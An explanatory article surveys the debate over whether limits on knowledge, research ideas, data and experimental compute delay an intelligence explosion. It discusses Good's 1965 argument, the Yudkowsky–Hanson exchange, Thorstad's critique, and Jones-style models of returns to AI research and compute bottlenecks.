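# Do limits of knowledge, data and training tasks delay an intelligence explosion?

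## The self-improvement loop and what could slow it

An intelligence explosion is progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that keeps accelerating because each AI system helps to build a better one. Some researchers expect one, perhaps soon. Others argue that it will come late, slowly or not at all, because improving AI depends on new ideas about algorithms, useful data, and tasks from which a system can still learn, and nobody can speed these up at will. The dispute goes back to a few sentences from 1965, and much of it concerns a step missing from those sentences.

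Researchers call the underlying cycle the self-improvement loop, or recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the second term very broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In that sense, the loop already exists. Ord's examples range from a 2016 project that used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks to the AI-written code and AI-run experiments of 2026. The remaining dispute is over whether the loop is, or will become, strong enough to keep accelerating.

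*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "explosion" only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. This is a much higher bar than the ordinary sense, which also covers a long, steep but finite run of acceleration. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capabilities will literally become infinite. On his account, the infinity only marks a date before which the mathematical model must stop matching reality.

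### Good's argument

The original argument for an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Good leaves one step unstated, which is that people designed the first such machine, so anything better than people at design should be able to improve on it. He concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be built within the twentieth century.

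Critics reject the word "unquestionably". Each machine could design a better one without causing an explosion. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some measure of intelligence, the next adds 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never passes 20 points.

So the argument needs a further premise about the size of the gains. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one, the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes this thesis as the key issue. Good's definition does not guarantee that it holds. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economists' terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if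 the loop runs short of something it needs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, shows that the premise could fail badly if performance grows only with the logarithm of the effort invested, as it does in many search problems. A system that invests 1,000 units of effort in itself would then get back about 6.908 units. If it invested those along with the original 1,000, it would get back 6.915, and the next round would return the same amount to three decimal places. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle".

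Good's claim was also more modest than some later versions. According to *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, it concerned how the explosion begins more than its extent or later speed. On this reading, Good meant that a machine of about human level would probably become significantly more than human in a short time. Someone who accepts this can still believe that progress later slows down, or stops at some limit well above the human level.

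### How developers train a model

Most of the AI systems at issue today are built around large language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the process of adjusting these weights.

The first stage is pretraining. A training program feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to give that token a higher probability next time. The size of the remaining error is called the loss. Nobody has to mark the answers because the text already contains them, but pretraining does depend on text that people have already written.

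Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a problem, such as finding a proof or repairing a program, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be another program, another model or a person. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. A model trained this way can find solutions that no one has written down. Developers need different inputs for this stage, namely problems at the right level of difficulty and a grader that can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

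All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation that a lab's chips perform. Training a model uses training compute, running a finished model uses inference compute, and testing new research ideas in trial runs uses experimental compute. A lab has to divide its chips among these uses. This will matter once AI systems do the research, because chips that are running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time.

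In ordinary use, a model's weights are frozen, and an article from the University of Sydney concludes from this that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. But a model with frozen weights can still write the training code for its successor, and Ord counts that as self-improvement just as much as a system editing its own files. Frozen weights do mean that the loop moves in rounds, each with a period of research and a training run, so the time one round takes (Ord's "generation time") limits the speed of the loop.

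### The loop and its strength

Research effort makes algorithms more efficient. More efficient algorithms, together with training compute and data, make AI systems more capable. More capable systems then do more and better research, which increases research effort again.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs half the compute is twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure of it, the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They report that algorithmic progress cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

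Elasticity, a term from economics, measures the strength of each link. It is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes a model half a per cent more capable, the elasticity of capability to efficiency is 0.5. The elasticities of successive links multiply. If one per cent more capability produces 1.4 per cent more algorithmic improvement per month, then one per cent more efficiency, through its effect on capability, leads to 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 per cent more improvement per month.

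Efficiency also affects later research directly, because past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find. Adding this direct effect gives the condition under which the loop accelerates on its own:

a + (b × c) > 1

Here *a* is the direct elasticity of new improvements to the efficiency already reached, *b* is the elasticity of new improvements to AI capability, and *c* is the elasticity of capability to efficiency. The threshold is 1 because if efficiency doubles and the improvement per month exactly doubles, the percentage growth rate stays the same. The rate rises only if improvement per month more than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this rising growth rate a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even though the number of human researchers, the stock of compute and the other outside inputs stay constant.

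The outcome is sensitive to these values, as some invented numbers show. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, the sum is 0.9. AI then helps research considerably, but progress still slows in percentage terms unless someone adds people or chips. If *b* is 1.4 instead, the sum is 1.1 and the loop accelerates, even though the AI systems in the two cases need not differ dramatically. Because *b* and *c* multiply, a low value of either limits the effect of the other. For example, if better algorithms hardly raise capability any more, it matters little how good the AI researchers are.

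These elasticities can rise as AI systems take over more of the research and fall as some input runs short, so an acceleration that sustains itself this year may not last.

The condition also deliberately leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which raise capability further. Cunningham and colleagues treat these economic loops separately and expect them to be slower. But the self-improvement loop may not have to stop when an input runs out, because the developer can often buy more with the revenue from its AI.

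### Three things a bottleneck can do

A bottleneck is an input that the loop needs, that other inputs cannot replace well, and that grows more slowly than they do. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and each of the three kinds of compute as candidates. Human labour could be a bottleneck if AI agents can do only part of the research process, for instance because they lack taste in choosing what to work on.

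An input that AI cannot improve limits the overall gain, as a calculation adapted from their example shows. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps, that each uses 50 units of compute, and that AI can help researchers improve only one of them. Making that step ten times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times more efficient reduces the total to 50.5. However much that step improves, overall efficiency can no more than double.

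What happens next depends on the neglected step. If AI learns to improve it a few years later, the loop resumes where it stopped. If human researchers keep making the step ten per cent more efficient each year without AI's help, the whole system improves at about the same rate. If the step is already as efficient as it can be, progress by this route ends. People call all three situations a "bottleneck", although they imply very different forecasts.

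If AI learns the missing skill late, the bottleneck delays the self-improvement loop, which cannot run properly until then but afterwards runs as it would have anyway. Good expected this kind of bottleneck. He thought that people would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and that ultraintelligent machines would produce all new machines only after that.

A slowly growing input slows the self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction, which he expressly offers as a simple process to think with and not as an argument by analogy. In December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team achieved a self-sustaining reaction in the first nuclear pile. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, just above the 1 needed to sustain the reaction. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed because they came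 from the further decay of fission products. Without them the figure would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away, so its growth had to wait for them, and the intensity doubled about every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reaction's dependence on a small share of delayed neutrons therefore made its growth over a thousand times slower but didn't stop it.

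A ceiling on AI capabilities differs from a delay. AI would reach the capabilities below the ceiling roughly when it would have anyway, but would never reach those above it. Someone who thinks a lack of data will permanently hold AI at about the level of its human teachers is therefore predicting that no explosion will happen, and it would be a mistake to record that view in a forecast as "twenty years later".

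A ceiling also doesn't rule out an explosion below it. Ord observes that exponential growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, and that faster-than-exponential growth in AI could end in the same way. If the curve flattens only many orders of magnitude above where it started, an explosion will still have happened. The height of the ceiling therefore matters a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out the basic operations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50 per cent efficiency, they can improve by at most a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much more room to improve.

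These effects are hard to tell apart while they are happening, because a flat stretch in a graph of AI progress looks much the same whichever one is causing it. One effect can also turn into another, as when a limit set by a fixed stock of data becomes a slower rate of progress once someone pays to collect more. Only the late start and the slower loop are delays, and estimating either in years requires knowing whether the missing input is growing and what makes it grow.

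### Knowledge as the scarce input

The idea that a lack of knowledge limits AI is nearly as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. In the 1970s the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which reasoned from facts and rules that their builders had obtained from human specialists. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described systems that had reached expert-level performance in scientific and medical inference, and listed acquiring the experts' knowledge among the important problems in building them.

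By the mid-1980s this had become known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained of both the bottleneck and brittleness, the tendency of expert systems to fail outside their narrow subject. They thought machines would need a substantial base of real-world knowledge before they could overcome the bottleneck by learning for themselves. Decades of work had convinced them that machine learning had trouble scaling up without one. Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, generalized this into a "Knowledge Principle", which holds that to perform a complex task well, a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates.

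CYC was an attempt to supply that knowledge by hand. Lenat and colleagues planned to spend a decade building a large store of everyday facts and rules of thumb, and methods for reasoning over them. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that the project had taken a person-century of effort since 1984 and that its staff had entered about a million commonsense axioms. That is about 10,000 axioms per person per year, or forty per working day. If this were the only way to get knowledge into a machine, Good's intelligence explosion would be delayed for a very long time.

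Language models later picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text that people had written for other purposes, without anyone entering axioms. Lenat and Feigenbaum seem to have been right about how much a capable system has to know, but too pessimistic about whether it could acquire that knowledge by learning. Seen from 2026, their bottleneck was a delay of about three decades, which ended when an easier source of the same knowledge turned up. That is a reason for caution about later claims of similar bottlenecks, but it is far from proof that an easier source always turns up.

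The economist Robin Hanson revived the question in his long public argument with Yudkowsky. The central issue was whether capability comes mainly from architecture (the design of the system that learns and reasons) or from content (the many particular things it knows). Hanson argued that it comes mostly from content, which accumulates slowly and in many places at once. If he was right, a clever redesign puts an AI project only slightly ahead, because the project still has to gather the content it needs.

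Yudkowsky's case for architecture starts from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have required exponentially more selection. Throughout history, people could not use their gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms. Because an AI could make such improvements to itself, Yudkowsky expects its growth curve to be sharply above the human one.

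Yudkowsky also sketches an opposing view, which he attributes to Hanson while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it as a fair summary. On this view, world economic growth has been roughly exponential for many decades, as billions of intelligent people make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds. There is no reason to think that moving from biological to silicon minds would change this, and any single AI would contribute little compared with the rest of the world. Yudkowsky cites a prediction of Hanson's in which the world economy comes to double in between a month and a year. The loop in this scenario is slower than in Yudkowsky's and leaves people some time to react, but growth is not capped at a low level.

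Neither argument establishes the conclusion by itself. Yudkowsky calls his own summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified", and it concerns only how hard it was to improve the brain. It leaves open how much a good brain must learn before it can do anything remarkable, and people with modern brains lived for a very long time without science. The economic record comes entirely from a period in which the basic design of the human brain stayed fixed, so it cannot show what happens when that design improves too.

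Language models have not settled the matter, because they offer some evidence for each side. They need vast quantities of content, as Hanson's side would expect. Yet one general design absorbed that content within a few years, because people had already written it down. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a newsletter essay from about 2023, applies the older worry to language models, arguing that knowledge is what ultimately matters and that the number of tokens in a training set is a poor measure of it. Another trillion words that repeat what the model already knows would add little knowledge.

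The self-improvement loop requires only the knowledge that helps to improve AI, which weakens the argument from content more than its defenders tend to allow. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. A system might know very little about how a hospital runs and still discover a faster way to train its successor. The missing knowledge would then delay the explosion's effects on medicine while the loop continued to accelerate. Missing content would slow the loop only if AI research required it and no lab could find it in existing text or produce it quickly on its own machines.

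## Finding better algorithms and testing them

An AI system that tries to improve its successor has to find a better algorithm and usually has to run experiments to test it. Both steps could slow self-improvement. Ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments need chips, which a lab can't produce by adding more AI researchers.

### The Jones model

Most recent work on the supply of ideas starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 as a general account of technological growth. Applied to AI, it becomes

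dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its improvement per unit of time, L is research labour, and δ is a constant for productivity per researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much a bigger workforce helps. According to Ord, λ is usually 1 or below because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by about half.

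The exponent β (beta) determines how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency makes the next one per cent of improvement twice as hard to get. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows the effect on the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If L stays fixed and β is positive, this rate falls as A rises, so a constant number of human researchers makes slower percentage progress over time. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by noting that better technology had also supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

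AI could supply extra researchers much faster. Suppose that AI systems can do all of the research. The workforce is then the number of copies that a lab can run, which is proportional to its compute (C) times A, because algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many researchers. Replacing L with C × A, and absorbing any constant into δ, gives

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

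With compute constant, progress speeds up if λ exceeds β, because the growth rate then rises as efficiency rises, and slows if β is larger. This is the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration in different notation, with 1 − β as the direct effect of past discoveries and λ as the effect that runs through AI capability. According to Ord, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made the same substitution in 1985 for AI labour that speeds up the improvement of computer chips.

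A small difference in β can change the outcome. In this example, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The table compares two values of β after ten doublings, when efficiency has risen 1,024-fold.

| After ten doublings of efficiency | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the AI workforce | 1,024 times larger | 1,024 times larger |
| Effect of this workforce on output (1,024^0.6) | 64 times | 64 times |
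| Difficulty of the next percentage gain (1,024^β) | 32 times | 181 times |
| Growth rate compared with the start | 2 times | 0.35 times |
| Time to double efficiency again | 3 months | about 17 months |
| Time that the ten doublings took | 3 years 9 months | 8 years 4 months |

Ideas get much harder to find in both cases, but with β at 0.5, the workforce grows fast enough to more than make up for it. Taken literally, the equation would then give infinitely many further doublings within another 3 years and 9 months, so it must stop being accurate before then.

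How much research labour an efficiency gain adds depends on which kind of efficiency improves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), a paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes two meanings of A. If A is inference efficiency, which determines how much compute a finished model needs to run, doubling it doubles the number of AI researchers. If A is training efficiency, doubling it produces a more capable model instead of more copies. The equation then holds only if the gain in capability is worth twice as many researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". The real gain could be smaller, or it could be larger, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Ord adds that an equation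 about efficiency describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research time to make themselves more intelligent.

Even a loop that fails the condition could start with a large increase in the pace of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Together, these figures suggest a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers. If automation multiplied the workforce by a thousand and λ were 0.6, research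 would at first go 63 times faster. If β were 0.75, the pace would then decline, but so gradually that efficiency could double about 40 times before the pace fell back to today's rate. Progress could therefore become much faster without continuing to accelerate. A major weakness of this calculation is that it treats labour as the only input to research that grows or matters.

### Estimating the return to research

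Researchers can rarely measure λ and β separately, but the ratio λ/β is easier to estimate. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady percentage rates, the equation implies that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives λ/β. This ratio, usually written r, is the return to research, which is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent. As long as β is positive, λ exceeds β exactly when r exceeds 1. The worked example had returns of 1.2 and 0.8.

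The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites their finding that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, only by putting far more labour and money into research. Thorstad finds a similar pattern in drug development, where American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

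These figures are good evidence that β is positive, but a positive β doesn't rule out acceleration. In the semiconductor case, doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over 4 doublings. The return is the ratio of the two, about 5, which is far above the threshold of 1. Chips did not improve explosively because people, rather than chips, did the research. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as on people, so the figure overstates what researchers alone contributed. Still, semiconductors are one of the standard examples of ideas getting harder to find, and the same return in AI research would easily be enough for an explosion.

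For AI itself, the first difficulty is establishing how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) put progress in pretraining at a factor of 3 per year. For the whole process of building a model, Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate a factor of 3.5 and Ho (2026) a factor of 10. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of four and a half months, or a little over a factor of 6 per year. The choice of estimate matters because, if research effort triples each year, progress by a factor of 3 gives a return of 1, while progress by a factor of 10 gives a return of 2.1.

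This spread arises partly because the estimates measure different things. A figure for pretraining, for example, leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else that happens later. The efficiency of running models may be improving even faster. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task, although cheaper hardware accounts for some of this.

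*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho, examines the returns directly by surveying methods and evidence. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines them for AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that both works point to a positive β. Erdil and colleagues found it possible that the returns are high enough to sustain the loop once AI does the research, but their evidence was imperfect and varied from one area to another.

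Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which covers three subfields of AI research. Its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent credible intervals, which show where the true value probably lies given the data and the model, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71, and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values below 1, so in those subfields the data are compatible with a loop that fizzles out.

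The central values, averaged over the subfields, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress, starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The calculation assumes full automation at the start, a return that stays constant while efficiency rises more than 300-fold, and no other bottleneck.

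A λ of 1.40 is somewhat suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, whereas λ should be at most 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The speed of the acceleration depends on λ as well as on the ratio r. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, as in the worked example, the tenfold speed-up takes about 37 months instead of 17. That would still be a huge change, but governments and companies would have more than twice as long to respond.

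One likely reason for such a high estimate is that compute grew along with the number of researchers. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra compute, and Chan and colleagues accept that this would make r too high. Other flaws could make r too low. For instance, most estimates leave out progress after pretraining. Ho and Whitfill also measured the workforce by counting people who had published in a field, so the result depends on how the field is defined. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth rates of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether the equations hold for a workforce that suddenly grows a thousandfold.

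Some early evidence suggests that λ could be low when the researchers are AIs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found cheap improvements at first but hardly any more after spending a few thousand dollars, while the returns to paying human contributors declined much less. This was only one run on one task, but if extra AI effort mostly repeats work already done, a thousand copies of a model may be worth far less than a thousand people.

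### Thorstad's argument and the replies to it

Thorstad uses the history of research productivity to argue that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish caught live in shallow water and bite easily, while the remaining ones are shrewder and live deeper. A new fisherman would face the same remaining fish. He argues that AI researchers will likewise run into diminishing returns, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. He concedes that AI would have one advantage, because some of the decline in human research productivity comes from the growing stock of knowledge that scientists have to master, and machines are good at holding large amounts of knowledge.

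Thorstad argues against a strong version of the thesis, in which intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That requires high growth through many rounds of self-improvement, and even a slight fall in productivity per round adds up. He thinks defenders need strong evidence that growth would last that long, and he finds their evidence weak. Chalmers, for example, supported his proportionality thesis by observing that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained.

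The most direct reply is a comment under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter accepts that each doubling of intelligence may be harder than the last, but argues that progress can still accelerate if the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty. This happens in the worked example with β at 0.5, where ideas become 32 times harder to find and progress still doubles in speed. Thorstad is right that small losses compound, but so do the gains from a growing workforce, and his evidence from other industries doesn't show which would compound faster in AI. He is also right that the difficulty is a property of the problem, but this concerns only β, while a self-improving AI changes L.

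The commenter also argues that the strongest argument for an explosion doesn't depend on any measure of intelligence. It would be enough for the price of a researcher-year of work to keep falling until AI supplied orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do. This partly answers another of Thorstad's objections, that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Linear gains are also hard to interpret, because whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. On chess's Elo scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in odds.

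Thorstad's case is strongest on the need for growth to last. Another reader asked why an explosion would have to last more than a few days to change history. One reply was that a short burst of acceleration would resemble world population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Whether a short burst would change history depends on its size. The projection by Chan and colleagues needs eight or nine doublings at a constant return to reach a tenfold speed-up, and they agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. No one has good evidence about how far off those limits are. Anyone who projects acceleration across many orders of magnitude is assuming a constant return far beyond the range of the data, though this doesn't refute the thesis.

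### The argument from computational complexity

Some critics think the general difficulty of computational problems rules out an intelligence explosion. For many interesting problems, the work needed grows very steeply with the size of the problem. The writer Ramez Naam applies this to AI design. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 per cent of the AI's own level.

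In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern replies that such results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases of a problem, while engineers can settle for good approximations. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a classic intractable problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. The theory also ignores constant factors, so two systems can differ enormously in what they achieve even if difficulty rises equally steeply for both. Naam's argument also assumes fixed computing resources, although a capable AI could obtain more.

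Gwern's reply refutes the claim of impossibility but does not show that designing better AI is easy. Naam's square law is a guess about how quickly returns diminish, and the record of AI research is better evidence of that rate than worst-case complexity theory.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

The Jones equation does not include experiments. But AI labs test many of their ideas by training models, and if AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run fewer experiments. A larger or cleverer workforce might choose its experiments better and run smaller ones, or it might spend most of its time waiting for experiments to run.

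Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. It is the percentage by which firms raise the amount of compute they use per worker when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits the result. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for the loop when the stock of compute is fixed:

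- If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β.
- If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research effort counts. With a share of one half, λ/2 has to exceed β.
- If it is below 1, β has to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant team of people could then produce an explosion without any AI.

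The differences are large even in the short run. In the earlier example, with a thousandfold increase in the workforce and λ at 0.6, research went 63 times faster when labour was the only input. If labour and compute contribute equally at the start, it goes about 8 times faster at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, it goes at most about 1.5 times faster, however many AI researchers the lab adds.

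To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of compute from rental rates for the chips each company probably used. Then they looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

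In the baseline analysis, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58. As compute became much cheaper, the labs increased their compute per employee so much that the two inputs look like good substitutes. If so, a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

Accounting for growth in the size of models changes the result. Researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. If so, a lab whose research compute and largest training run both grow tenfold can't run any more useful experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of the amount of compute, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect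 complements, so extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same spending patterns lead to opposite answers because the price of a single calculation fell sharply while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, the labs spent a shrinking share of their money on staff. If the relevant input is calculations, the labs were shifting towards something that had become cheaper, as firms do when they can substitute one input for another. If it is frontier-sized experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, as firms do when they can't replace it.

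Better algorithms don't remove a shortage of frontier-sized experiments. They reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given effective size, but they increase the effective size of the frontier model by the same factor, so researchers can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. Learning to extrapolate from small experiments would help. If researchers could reliably predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But that is a one-time gain, and for an explosion the ability to extrapolate would have to keep improving.

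Whitfill and Wu have good reasons for not choosing between their results. The baseline uses better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. The frontier-experiment analysis has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. The resulting data therefore provide very little evidence of how labs respond when that number does change.

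The ratio of experimental compute to training compute is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio was constant, because the error shifts every observation equally. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong.

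The baseline result also depends on the choice of data and method. Restricting the data to 2020 and later lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. It is close enough to 1 that the intermediate case, where only labour's share counts, deserves attention. In the worked example with β at 0.5, progress would accelerate only if labour's share were more than five-sixths.

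The labs could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing what they achieve. That would be expensive, so they also suggest simply asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Improvements that work only at large scale

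Some algorithmic improvements help mainly in large models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of training compute but fairly small ones when there is little. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 per year at small scale and 2.5 per year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 8 and nearly 100.

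This undermines the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress. Researchers typically credit algorithms with any improvement that extra compute can't explain, as if a better algorithm multiplied the value of every chip equally. If some of the gains appeared only because training runs were growing, they would not have appeared on a fixed stock of chips, which the Jones equation assumes when it predicts an explosion from better algorithms alone.

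Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model, in which algorithms improve capability only up to a level set by the training compute. Suppose that compute is 100 units, that capability equals compute times algorithmic quality, and that quality above 100 does not help until compute grows. Raising quality from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could then keep making discoveries without improving capability until the lab had more chips. Testing also becomes harder, because an idea that helps only large models will look useless in a small experiment.

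The labs may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for anything else. That would make an explosion more plausible, since AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could search instead for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups with little compute already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but nobody has shown that such methods exist or that they would improve as fast as methods for large scale have.

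Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns to research ideas would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they warn that the data are limited and the models stylised. Given the wide intervals around r, "might well not" would be safer than "would not". They call the evidence on compute for experiments mixed. They read the limited data as ruling out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and they see arguments on both sides about whether experiments do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research could improve the methods.

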